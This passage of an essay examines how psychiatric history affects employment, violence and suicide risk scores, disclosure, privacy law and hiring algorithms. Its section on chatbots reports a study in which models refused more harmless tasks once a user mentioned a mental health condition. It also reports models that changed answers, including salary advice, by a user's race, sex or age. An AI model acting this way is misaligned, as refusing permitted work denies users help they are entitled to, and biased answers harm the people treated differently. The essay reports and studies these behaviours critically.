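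Those findings support an employer's worry about someone who is still recovering. They are much weaker evidence about a person who has been well for six years. Most of the jobs were also not dangerous.

Aviation is a closer comparison. Australia has long let some pilots and air traffic controllers work while taking antidepressants if their condition is stable and doctors monitor them. Ross and colleagues (2007) compared licence holders who worked while taking antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 with similar licence holders who took none, and found no significant difference in accidents and incidents. Accidents are so rare that the comparison could have missed a modest increase. The pilots had also passed a medical assessment, so the study supports assessing people individually but doesn't show that depression is harmless in a cockpit.

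Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately flew an airliner into a French mountain in 2015 and killed the 149 other people on board, had suffered from severe depression during his training. People who favour strict rules can cite his case, because even a tiny risk deserves attention when one person can kill so many. But Lubitz was seriously ill again when he crashed the plane and had hidden this from his employer. The French investigators thought fear of losing his licence and income probably contributed to his silence. Banning every pilot with a history of depression would have stopped Lubitz from flying, but it would also give other pilots more reason to avoid doctors.

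Low employment among people with severe mental illness doesn't necessarily mean that they can't work. Staff in a programme called Individual Placement and Support help people look for an ordinary job straight away and keep supporting them once they have it. In fifteen trials of the programme that Bond and colleagues reviewed in 2012, about 59 per cent of participants found ordinary paid work, compared with 23 per cent of people who received other services. Many people in the comparison groups could evidently have worked with the right help, although finding a job isn't the same as doing it well.

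### How well the clinical scores work

Psychiatrists already use scores to predict violence, mostly for patients leaving secure hospitals, many of whom went there after committing a crime. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 such tools. It measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later offends had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The four tools with enough good data on violent offending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72.

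Few of the studies reported more practical measures. In the nine that did for violent offending, sensitivity ranged from 33 to 80 per cent and specificity from 55 to 85 per cent, so the invented railway score would be among the better ones. Positive predictive values ranged from 30 to 74 per cent, much higher than the railway score's 4 per cent, largely because about 12 per cent of these patients have a new violent conviction within two years of discharge. The same tools would produce mostly false alarms among job applicants. Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, and 88 per cent of the participants were men.

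*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. It found that the algorithms were no better than the older questionnaires at predicting suicide, despite researchers' hopes. These algorithms use a computer to find patterns in thousands of medical records. In studies that followed a group of patients over time, they flagged only 45 per cent of the people who died by suicide (sensitivity) and correctly classified about 95 per cent of those who did not as low risk (specificity). About 6 per cent of the people they flagged died by suicide. When the algorithms predicted self-harm that needed hospital treatment, about 17 per cent of the people flagged went on to have it.

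Some individual studies look far more impressive. In one, researchers chose a sample of 600 children so that nearly half had harmed themselves, and an algorithm had a positive predictive value of 90 per cent for self-harm. If only 1.5 per cent of the children had harmed themselves, roughly the yearly rate in the general population, the algorithm's positive predictive value would be about 14 per cent.

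Spittal and colleagues show how much depends on the base rate by applying a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the algorithms achieved, to different groups:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
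| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even the high figures at the bottom are less useful than they look, because doctors usually need to know who is in danger in the next few days or weeks, and base rates over that period are much lower.

### Using a score to help, exclude or detain

Whether 6 per cent is too low depends on what happens to the people a score flags. Let B be the harm that an intervention prevents when the prediction is right, and C the harm it does when the prediction is wrong. If the intervention always works, it does more good than harm when the probability of the outcome is above C ÷ (B + C). If a needless phone call from a nurse does one unit of harm and a call that prevents a suicide attempt does 99 units of good, it is worth calling anyone with a risk above 1 per cent. If locking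 up a harmless person for a year is half as bad as the violent crime that detention would prevent, the threshold is 33 per cent.

Doctors already use risk scores to decide when to offer treatment. British guidelines recommend offering statins to people with a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Nine out of ten people at that threshold would have neither even without statins, but few of them feel wronged by the offer, which they can refuse.

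Spittal and colleagues nevertheless advise against using the algorithms to find patients at risk or to decide who gets treatment, because they argue that using scores sends intensive help largely to the wrong people. They would give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm an assessment of their needs, treatment for problems that can change, and follow-up care. Their argument is persuasive where hospitals use a score to ration care, because someone with a low score may be sent home with nothing, and most suicides occur in that group. It is less persuasive where a score only adds a phone call to what everyone receives. Spittal and colleagues also discuss a simulation in which active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective in some circumstances. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) says the usefulness of such models is debated.

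Help can also be coercive. Spittal and colleagues mention psychiatric hospitalisation as a treatment that scores might help to allocate. If a patient can't refuse it, being hospitalised because of a false alarm would harm her far more than an unwanted phone call would.

Ogonah and colleagues recommend that hospitals use a violence risk score to decide how long patients stay only if it has high sensitivity, so that it misses few dangerous people. This puts public safety first, but a harmless patient has more to fear from low specificity, which makes the score more likely to label him dangerous and could keep him locked up for years. He also can't easily prove the score wrong, because he has no chance to show how he would have behaved outside.

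*Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* lists being male and being young at the time of a first offence among the best-supported risk factors for violence, and says that assessment tools often combine such factors. So some psychiatrists already count sex and age when they assess a patient. But researchers have tested the tools mainly on offenders and patients in secure hospitals, and nobody scores healthy young men to detain the most dangerous ones. A state that detains a patient because of a score should be able to explain why it wouldn't detain a healthy man with the same probability of violence. It might say that the patient can't make decisions about his own treatment, or that hospital care would help him. If neither is true, the diagnosis seems to have deprived him of a protection that everyone else keeps.

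### What would settle the railway's dispute

None of these studies followed people like Ana, who had one serious episode, recovered, and then did a dangerous job for years. A useful study would link psychiatric records to railway incident reports, compare drivers of the same age, sex and experience, and group them by how long they had been well. It would also record the company doctor's conclusion about each driver, because the railway needs to know whether an old hospital stay predicts anything that the doctor's examination doesn't.

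If 2 per cent of former patients and 1 per cent of other drivers had an incident during such a study, it would need about 2,300 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few railways employ that many former psychiatric patients, so several countries would probably have to combine their records.

The best test of a suicide risk score would be a trial in which randomly chosen hospitals use the score to decide which patients get extra help, while the others give every patient the same good care. If fewer patients harmed themselves in the hospitals using the score, it would be worth using despite its false alarms.

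Drivers who expect to lose their jobs may avoid doctors, or pay for private care and say nothing. The railway study's records would then count them as never having been ill, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

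## Whether it matters how the mental health status became known

Interviewers at the railway can see most unchosen physical traits, such as Dora's birthmark. A driver can keep depression out of the railway's records, and the railway learns about Ana's hospital stay only if she mentions it, someone else passes it on, a manager guesses it, or a program predicts it.

*Philosophical Perspectives on the Stigma of Mental Illness* (Nowak 2018) discusses the sociologist Erving Goffman, who thought of stigma as an attribute that deeply discredits a person in the eyes of others. He called people like Dora "discredited" and people like Ana "discreditable". Dora has to deal with how others react to what they see, while Ana has to control what they know. Some physical conditions, such as epilepsy, are usually hidden, and mental illness is sometimes visible, as when a man shouts at voices on a platform.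 But most people with a psychiatric history can hide it, so others can wrong them by finding out.

Nowak rejects the idea of protecting people by no longer labelling them as mentally ill, because doctors need diagnoses to predict and treat illness, and many patients find a diagnosis helpful. Some record of Ana's illness will therefore exist, so the important question is who else learns of it and how.

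### Telling people and keeping quiet

Puddifoot (2019), in *Disclosure of Mental Health*, argues that many people with a mental health condition risk being misjudged whether they tell others or not. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a person discloses her condition, others are likely to apply stereotypes to her.
2. People who apply a stereotype tend to notice and remember whatever fits it, so they are likely to misjudge her.
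3. If she says nothing, others will interpret her behaviour as if she had no condition.
4. Where the condition explains the behaviour, they are likely to misjudge her in that case too.

The second step includes several mistakes. A manager who knows about Ana's illness may remember the one shift she missed but not the hundred she worked, or assume she is like the last former patient he met. If she tries to correct him, he may think her illness makes her a poor judge of herself.

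The surveys that Puddifoot cites show that people expect to be misjudged if they disclose a mental health condition. More than half of the mental health service users in one British survey feared disclosing their condition because of stigma and discrimination, and 51 per cent of service users in a survey wanted the public to hear the message "see me, not the illness". In yearly British surveys from 2008 to 2011, between 87 and 91 per cent of service users reported discrimination. Almost half of the female doctors in an American survey thought they had met the criteria for a mental illness but had not sought treatment, many of them because of stigma. These figures are old, and they record fears and experiences, not how often disclosure leads to a wrong judgement.

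For the third step, Puddifoot reviews the main philosophical theories of how people work out what others are thinking. We may imagine ourselves in the other person's place, apply a rough theory of how people behave, assume that they are rational, or fit what they do into a familiar kind of story. Each method goes wrong if the other person's thoughts are unusual and we don't know it. One of Puddifoot's examples is a student with anxiety who skips class whenever she has to present her work. A teacher who doesn't know about the anxiety may think she is lazy, while one who does could let her contribute to a group project without speaking in public.

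Puddifoot argues that many people who don't realise they are seriously ill do realise it once they are better, and so can disclose it then. In one study of patients in remission, everyone with bipolar disorder and 60 per cent of those with schizophrenia knew they had the condition. Disclosure can also help others understand what a person does, even if they can't understand the delusion behind it. A neighbour who can't imagine believing that a lizard is growing inside his chest can still see why someone who believed it might try to cut it out.

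The anxious student faces a real dilemma, but Ana has little to gain from disclosure. She has no symptoms, so her colleagues don't need to know about the hospital to understand her. If she keeps quiet, they may wonder about a gap in her work history or her dislike of night shifts, but little else. If she tells them, she runs the full risk of being stereotyped. People whose condition still affects what they do have the most to gain from disclosure, but they also face the harshest stereotypes.

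Ana could tell only the people she trusts, but they may hold the same stereotypes, and everyone else will still lack the information. Puddifoot concludes that the solution depends mostly on other people. Employers and governments can, for instance, arrange more contact between patients and other people, or change the words they use. After Japanese psychiatrists replaced a name for schizophrenia that meant "split mind", one study found that people associated the new name less strongly with criminals.

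### When a record keeps people away from treatment

A rule that counts treatment against drivers may discourage some of them from seeing a doctor. It then takes drivers who got help off the road and misses those who avoided it.

Whether this makes the railway less safe depends on how many drivers the rule scares off. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 drivers become depressed. Without the rule, 800 get treatment and 200 don't. The risk of a serious incident is 1 per cent for a treated driver and 4 per cent for an untreated one, so the railway can expect 16 incidents. Now suppose it dismisses everyone who gets treatment and hires replacements with a risk of 0.5 per cent. If the rule deters *x* of the 800 from treatment, then:

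expected incidents = 0.04 × (200 + *x*) + 0.005 × (800 − *x*) = 12 + 0.035*x*

If the rule deters nobody from getting help, it prevents four incidents. It does more harm than good once it deters more than about 114 drivers, or one in seven of those who would otherwise have got help.

A survey of pilots gives some idea of how large the effect could be. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous 2022 survey of 1,220 members of the main French pilots' union. Of these, 28 per cent did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their medical certificate, and 54 per cent would report symptoms if their career were safe. Many pilots skipped these questions, and among those who answered, the shares were 36 and 78 per cent.

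About 24 per cent of the pilots who kept quiet scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for an anxiety disorder, compared with 6 per cent of those who were not holding back. Pilots with worries may also have been keener to answer the survey. In the previous year 114 pilots had seen a psychiatrist or psychologist about their mental health, while only 21 had gone to an occupational doctor or medical examiner, so some evidently get help and keep it from the people who decide whether they may fly. Overconfidence, as well as fear, can keep pilots quiet. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, notes that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less sure of their colleagues'.

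American pilots have similar reasons to keep quiet. According to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026), an expert panel found that about 20 per cent of pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health problem are at first disqualified from work. Getting approval for an antidepressant can take more than a year, and a pilot who changes the dose may have to stop flying for three months. Although most people who report a problem are not disqualified, a pilot with a mortgage may not want to take the risk.

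In September 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill meant to encourage pilots and air traffic controllers to seek mental health care early. A second bill would make the Federal Aviation Administration publish clear guidance on which medicines pilots and controllers may take. The sponsors blame long delays that can ground even people with minor or well-managed conditions (*Mental Health in Aviation Act*, Office of Senator John Hoeven). If they are right, faster decisions might improve safety as much as more lenient ones.

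Doctors and lawyers face questions about their mental health history when they apply for a licence. *Fatal drug overdoses in healthcare workers* cites research in which American doctors were 20 per cent less likely to seek help in states whose licence forms had overly intrusive questions about that history. The figure probably comes from a 2017 survey led by Liselotte Dyrbye, which measured doctors' reluctance to seek help, not whether they sought it. In *Stigma and barriers to seeking mental health care among emergency department providers*, more than half of the trainee doctors surveyed named medical licensing as a barrier to care. One physician assistant pointed out that the question about mental health usually comes alongside questions about crimes.

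Better questions on licensing forms would address only part of what keeps clinicians from seeking mental health care. *Gaps in Mental Health Care–Seeking Among Health Care Providers* surveyed 2,603 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2022 and 2023. Only 38 per cent of those in severe distress had sought care. The most common obstacles included difficulty getting time off, cost and worries about confidentiality.

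In a 2014 survey of more than 3,000 students at fifteen American law schools, 45 per cent said a possible threat to their bar admission would discourage them from seeking help for a mental health problem. That year, the US Department of Justice concluded that Louisiana's questions to bar applicants about their diagnoses discriminated against disabled people, and the state agreed to change them.

Several states have also changed their questions to doctors. In 2018 the Federation of State Medical Boards recommended asking only about conditions that currently impair a doctor's work and are not being properly treated. A doctor who is getting effective treatment can truthfully answer no to this question, so it encourages treatment, which the old questions penalised. But it relies on doctors to recognise and admit that they are impaired, which Lubitz did not do. A regulator worried about this can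 look at evidence of conduct, such as complaints from colleagues, without asking who has seen a psychiatrist.

### What employers may ask and record

The Americans with Disabilities Act limits when an employer in the United States may ask about mental health. Before offering Ana a job, the railway may not ask whether she has been in a psychiatric hospital or takes medication, but it may ask whether she can do the job's tasks. After making an offer, it may ask medical questions and require an examination, provided that it does the same for everyone entering the same kind of job. It must keep the answers in a confidential medical file, separate from her ordinary personnel record.

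This order has a practical advantage. If the railway withdraws its offer after the examination, Ana can be fairly sure why, and the railway has to defend its reason, for instance by showing that she would be a direct threat. If it had asked about her mental health on the application form, it could have rejected her and said that someone else had more experience.

The act also covers people whom an employer "regards as" disabled. This protects an applicant whose manager wrongly concludes from a gap in her employment record that she had a breakdown. Since 2008 she hasn't had to show that the manager thought the condition was severe, although conditions that are both minor and short-lived don't count. But someone who qualifies only because of what the employer believes has no right to an accommodation. Even a person with a current disability usually has to make her needs known to get one. Ana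 can't ask for day shifts and keep the reason entirely to herself, so the law only partly resolves Puddifoot's dilemma.

In Great Britain, section 60 of the Equality Act 2010 stops employers from asking about an applicant's health before offering her work or adding her to a pool of candidates for future offers. Exceptions include questions about what adjustments she needs for the interview and whether she can carry out a task intrinsic to the job. A railway could use the second exception to ask whether she is fit to drive a train, but a bookshop would struggle to justify asking about depression.

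An applicant can't sue simply because an employer asked a forbidden question, since only the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce the ban on asking. But if the employer relied on her answer and she brings a discrimination claim, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate.

British law can also protect people from mistaken beliefs about their health. Lisa Coffey, a police officer with slight hearing loss, could do her job well, but another force refused her a transfer because it feared her hearing would get worse. In 2019 the Court of Appeal held that the force had discriminated against her because of a disability it wrongly thought she had or would develop. The railway's fear that Ana will relapse is much like the force's fear about Coffey's hearing.

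Both laws are clearer about asking than about guessing. A manager who reads Ana's old posts hasn't asked her anything, and if he rejects her she may never know why. Restrictions on questions can also encourage guessing. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to American employers before and after New Jersey and New York City banned questions about criminal records on application forms. Among employers who had to remove the question, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the ban and 43 per cent more after it, apparently because employers used race as a proxy for a criminal record. An employer who can't ask about illness might likewise start to distrust every unexplained gap in a CV. That would hurt people who took time off to care for a parent as well as people who had been ill.

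### Guessing from posts and voices

Programs can make such guesses on a much larger scale. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 683 American hospital patients with their medical records. From the language of the posts, they could identify patients with depression moderately well, with an area under the curve of about 0.7, similar to that of the violence scores psychiatrists use.

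Speech gives similar results. Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested a program that analyses about 25 seconds of speech for signs of moderate or severe depression. Measured against a standard questionnaire, it had a sensitivity of 71 per cent and a specificity of 74 per cent. If one in ten people in a group is depressed, fewer than a quarter of the people it flags will be depressed. That may be good enough for a clinic that follows up with a proper conversation, but it would be a very poor basis for a decision that nobody checks.

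Many studies of social media treat people as patients if they have written something like "I was diagnosed with schizophrenia" online, and then train a program to tell them apart from other users. Sindhu Ernala and colleagues showed in 2019 that programs trained this way did well on similar posts but poorly on posts by actual patients with schizophrenia. People who disclose a diagnosis publicly probably write differently from those who keep it private.

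Programs can also work for some groups and fail for others. Sunny Rai and colleagues (2024) found that the language of Facebook posts predicted how depressed white Americans were but not black Americans, even when they trained the program on black users' posts. Frequent use of "I", which researchers had long considered a sign of depression, was associated with depression only among the white users.

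A false guess harms people differently from a false rumour, because the person usually doesn't know that anyone has made it. Ben knows his height and can prove it with a tape measure. A woman whom a program has wrongly marked as depressed can't correct the error until someone tells her about it, and if she then denies being ill, the manager may take her denial as a lack of insight. The program would also tend to miss Ana, because it looks for present symptoms and she has none. That works in her favour, but it shows that such tools detect something other than a psychiatric history.

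The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as especially sensitive and forbids organisations to process them without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this ban broadly. In 2022 it held that the ban covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, such as a spouse's name that shows someone's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy counts as health data, even though the buyer might have wanted it for somebody else. By that reasoning, a score that marks Ana as probably depressed should also count, whether or not it is right. She can ask to see the data an organisation holds about her and have mistakes corrected, but she first has to suspect that it holds any.

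In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation. A leaked draft would have reserved the strongest protection for data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which could have excluded most inferred conditions. The Commission dropped this from the published proposal but kept an exemption that would let AI developers process some leftover sensitive data under certain safeguards. The changes needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

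### Chatbots and signs of distress

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell an employer or, in some cases, a doctor. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) uses data released by OpenAI to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that it trains the chatbot to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones that build up over time. ChatGPT may then urge the user to contact a loved one or a crisis line. Since May 2026, users have also been able to name a "Trusted Contact", whom ChatGPT will alert if it detects a serious safety risk.

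Anthropic said in December 2025 that it uses a similar detection system for its chatbot, Claude. When the system detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a banner appears with helpline details.

ChatGPT alerts nobody unless the user has set up a contact in advance, and NPR found that few people would know to do so. The app didn't mention the feature to a new user. In voice mode, where the feature wasn't available, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be best to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to turn to somebody else if they feel they are a burden.

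False alarms are unavoidable here as well. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of users have a conversation in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would raise about seven false alarms for every correct one. These false alarms matter little if the user just sees a helpline number, but they matter more if the user's brother receives a message, because he will probably remember it.

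Chatbots may also treat someone differently because she has mentioned a condition, even if she is in no danger. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this with eight models, most of which newer ones have since replaced. Each model received 176 harmless tasks three times: with no information about the user, with a few lines about her job and hobbies, and with the same lines plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition". These are the shares of tasks that three of the models refused:

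| Model | No information | Job and hobbies | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 28% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Telling Opus that the user was a project coordinator who liked films had a slightly larger effect than telling it about her condition, so the results don't show that it was prejudiced. Given the number of models tested, the extra refusals after the disclosure could also be due to chance. The harmless tasks were variants of harmful ones, so caution was more justified than usual. In a smaller test with three of the models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. If a larger study confirmed that difference, it would be troubling, because people shouldn't get less help with a spreadsheet for being honest about their health.

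Online, people may have to guess even someone's race. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put real conversations from 1,396 people before questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who was asking. Two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, often answered differently depending on the writer's race, sex or age. They recommended lower starting salaries for non-white applicants with the same qualifications. With thousands of conversations, even small differences can be statistically significant, and the models may have reacted to what people talked about as well as to how they wrote. Still, not mentioning a trait may protect people less than they think. The study didn't cover mental health, but the same method would be well worth trying there.

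### Correct guesses made in order to help

The complaints so far have mostly been about mistakes and penalties. But if a program correctly infers from Ana's messages that she was once in a psychiatric hospital, and uses this only to offer her support, has anyone wronged her?

A friend who sees Ana's red eyes and asks whether she is all right has also made an inference about her mind, and only a very private person would object. One could argue that the program does nothing worse, since it uses only words that Ana chose to write. But the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson hold that people can have a right to privacy over facts inferred from public information, because someone who makes one thing public hasn't agreed to reveal everything that follows from it. By this reasoning, Ana didn't agree to tell anyone about the ward when she wrote about sleeping badly and disliking the smell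 of a certain disinfectant.

This explains why hidden traits raise a problem that visible ones rarely do. Ana can choose who knows about her mental health history, and she uses that choice to decide which friendships are close and which managers she trusts. A correct guess takes the choice away from her, just as a leak from the hospital would. Noticing Dora's birthmark doesn't do this to her, because she never had a choice about who would know.

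A British case shows why it matters who gives permission to reveal a person's distress. In October 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, a program that scanned Twitter posts for signs of distress. Anyone could sign up to get an email when a person they followed seemed to be struggling. The people whose posts it scanned hadn't agreed to this and usually didn't know about it. Some of them pointed out that a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend, and the charity withdrew Radar after nine days. The posts were public and Radar was meant to save lives, but it let other people decide who should learn that someone was in trouble.

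People at risk decide for themselves whether to use Trusted Contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that participants wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. A person who makes that choice has agreed to be inferred to be at risk and to the consequences, including some false alarms.

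Consent can't settle every case, since many people in danger won't have named anyone who may be told. If a man tells a chatbot that he has taken an overdose, and someone could reach him in time, his life matters more than his control over who knows. Doctors break confidentiality in emergencies for the same reason. He may still have lost privacy he was entitled to, which is a reason to tell as few people as possible and to explain to him afterwards what happened. This justification covers very little beyond present danger. It doesn't allow a company to keep a list of users who were once suicidal, or to pass one to an insurer.

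It also doesn't apply to Ana, who is well. Suppose she complains to a chatbot about her supervisor, and the chatbot, having inferred her mental health history, gently suggests that she call a helpline. The guess is right and the suggestion takes nothing from her, but she wanted advice about her supervisor, and the chatbot treated her complaint as a symptom, as her friend did when he left her waiting at the station and asked about her tablets.

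## Automated hiring tools and mental health

If the railway receives thousands of applications, a program may reject Ana before any manager sees her name. Whether that leaves her worse off depends on how human recruiters treat people like her.

### How recruiters respond to a psychiatric history

Researchers measure hiring discrimination by sending employers invented applications that differ in only one trait, then counting the replies. *Job applicants with a history of mental illness suffer in the labor market* (Hipes, 2016) describes an American experiment of this kind with software jobs. The applicant was always a well-qualified man who had been out of work for six months because of either a mental illness or a physical injury. Employers called back about 15 per cent of the applicants who mentioned mental illness and about 22 per cent of those who mentioned an injury. Time off work can't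 explain the difference, since both groups had the same amount. It also didn't matter whether the job was in an office or mostly at home, which counts against the idea that employers mainly fear awkward encounters with a former patient.

*The mark of mental health problems* (2021) reports an experiment in which 699 employers in Norway each received a pair of applications. The applicant who attributed a past break from work to mental health problems was about 27 per cent less likely to get an interview.

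A Belgian experiment had a different result. Baert, De Visschere and colleagues (2014), in *First Depressed, Then Discriminated Against?*, sent pairs of applications to 304 vacancies. Both applicants had been unemployed for a year. One explained that this was due to severe depression, now completely recovered from, and the other gave no reason. Each group received 40 interview invitations. This doesn't show that a past depression has no effect on hiring, because an unexplained year out of work may deter employers just as much. Male recruiters invited fewer of the formerly depressed applicants (12, against 20 of the others) and female recruiters invited more (28 against 20), though with such small numbers this difference could easily be misleading.

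IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* gives averages from many such experiments:

| Trait | Fewer positive replies than comparable applicants |
|---|---|
| Physical disability | 46% |
| Mental disability, such as past depression or autism | 38% |
| Less attractive appearance | 37% |
| Older age | 34% |
| Minority race, ethnicity or national origin | 29% |

These figures come from different countries and jobs, so the order of the rows may mean little. Some employers may also have had a fair reason to doubt that a blind or deaf applicant could do the job. Experiments that compare several conditions at once are more informative. *Disability discrimination in hiring*, by Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, reviewed 69 experiments and found that applicants with mental conditions fared worse in the vast majority of those comparing mental with physical conditions.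 Many of these experiments asked people to rate imaginary applicants, so they are weaker evidence about real hiring.

The review also includes a case roughly like Dora's birthmark. In one British experiment, applicants with a facial disfigurement got fewer replies for jobs that involved more contact with customers. Customer contact made no difference for wheelchair users.

Recruiters' doubts about former patients go beyond a fear of relapse. In *As If It Weren't Hard Enough Already* (2020), 425 recruiters judged invented candidates and expected those with a history of burnout to cope worse with pressure, and also to be worse at learning and less pleasant to work with. *Effectiveness of a Stigma Awareness Intervention on Reemployment* cites a survey in which 64 per cent of Dutch managers were reluctant to hire someone with a mental illness, and 30 per cent were reluctant even if the applicant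 had recovered. In an Australian survey reported in Education Today's *Mental Health Issues Disqualify Almost Half Job Candidates* (2026), 32 per cent of employers would not consider anyone with a history of mental illness, up from 25 per cent a year earlier.

Schwitter and colleagues report that when researchers added a positive reference and better skills to some wheelchair users' job applications in Britain, the gap in replies grew. If the same happened with mental illness, Ana's four years on the buses would help her less than they should.

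Not every experiment has found discrimination, though. Goulão (2024), in *Health conditions and discrimination in the labor market*, registered an experiment in France and Spain with applicants who used a wheelchair or had Asperger syndrome, a form of autism. According to an interim note written two-thirds of the way through, firms clearly weren't discriminating against applicants with a disability.

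A hiring program could be unfair and still be fairer than the average recruiter. But it can repeat the same mistake at every company that buys it, so it could affect many more applicants than one recruiter's prejudice does.

### Questions and tasks that resemble clinical tests

Employers have long used personality tests, and some come from medicine. Rent-A-Center, an American chain, made employees who wanted promotion answer questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use partly to diagnose mental disorders. Employees had to say, for example, whether they saw things that other people did not. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination under the Americans with Disabilities Act, even though the company said it only wanted to measure personality.

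Most modern hiring tests bear on mental health only indirectly. The most common model of personality includes neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious, sad or angry. People who have had depression tend to score higher on it, so an employer who rejects high scorers will reject them more often than other applicants, even if the test never mentions illness.

Kyle Behm's case drew attention to this problem. Behm, an American student, had taken time off university for treatment of bipolar disorder. In 2012 he applied for a low-paid job at a Kroger supermarket, and a friend who worked there told him that his personality test had ruled him out. Other retailers gave him similar tests. His father, a lawyer, noticed that some questions, such as whether his mood changed often during the day, resembled ones Behm had answered in hospital. The Behms complained about seven companies to the Equal Employment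 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Lowe's, one of the seven, later agreed to change its test. Behm died by suicide in 2019.

The agreement with Lowe's didn't establish the allegation that the tests unlawfully screened out people with bipolar disorder. The test questions' resemblance to hospital questions doesn't prove it either, because psychologists also ask healthy people about their moods. The retailers would have had a good defense if they could show that people who gave the "wrong" answers did the job worse, and that a less exclusionary test wouldn't have worked.

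A newer dispute concerns Emotify, a test that the American company Criteria Corporation sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match pictures of facial expressions to emotions. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company. Its complaint alleges that Emotify closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. It also argues that using such a test before a job offer is probably an illegal medical inquiry. The request for an investigation does not establish whether these claims are true.

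Psychiatric manuals include autism, but it is a developmental condition that few people would call an illness. People have it from early childhood and can't give it up, so in terms of control an autistic applicant is closer to Dora than to Ana. But the test concerns how his mind works. A counsellor may need to read faces, though a warehouse worker rarely does, and it isn't obvious that matching photographs to words measures this skill even in a counsellor.

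Programs that score video interviews could create a similar problem. Mazur's study of 25-second recordings showed that speech carries some signs of depression. A program that rewards an energetic voice may pick up the same signs, even if its developers did not intend it to.

### Why deleting the health question is not enough

If the railway removes Dora's photograph from her application, nothing else in it is likely to reveal her birthmark. Ana's illness is harder to remove because it affected the rest of her CV. She may have an eight-month gap, a job she left suddenly, or a course that took her longer than usual. In 2021, researchers at Harvard Business School reported that nearly half of the companies they surveyed filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months. Such a filter excludes an applicant who took eight months off work, whether for depression or an injury.

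A program can also learn to penalise gaps without anyone telling it to. Suppose, as an invented example, that the railway has records of 1,000 past applicants, of whom 100 were former psychiatric patients. Sixty of the former patients had a long gap in their CV, and so did 90 of the other 900 applicants. The managers knew who had been ill. They ignored the gaps and hired 10 per cent of the former patients and 30 per cent of the others.

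The railway now deletes the health field and trains a program to predict whom the managers would hire:

- Of the 150 people with a gap, the managers hired 6 former patients and 27 others, or 22 per cent.
- Of the 850 people without a gap, they hired 4 former patients and 243 others, or 29 per cent.

The program therefore predicts a lower chance for applicants with a gap, although no manager ever held a gap against anyone. If the railway rejects everyone whose predicted chance is below 25 per cent, it turns away 60 per cent of the former patients and 10 per cent of the other applicants.

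Deleting the field helped former patients somewhat. They were a third as likely as other applicants to be accepted by the old managers, and they are now 44 per cent as likely to pass. But the program now also rejects 90 people who were never ill, perhaps because they had been looking after a baby.

Something similar has happened with sex. Amazon trained an experimental program on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. In 2018 Reuters reported that the program had marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon had already abandoned the project.

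The same difficulty appears when researchers separate the effect of names from that of other wording. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,484 CVs in male and female versions and asked each model to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male version. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between about a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which would have remained if the name had been removed.

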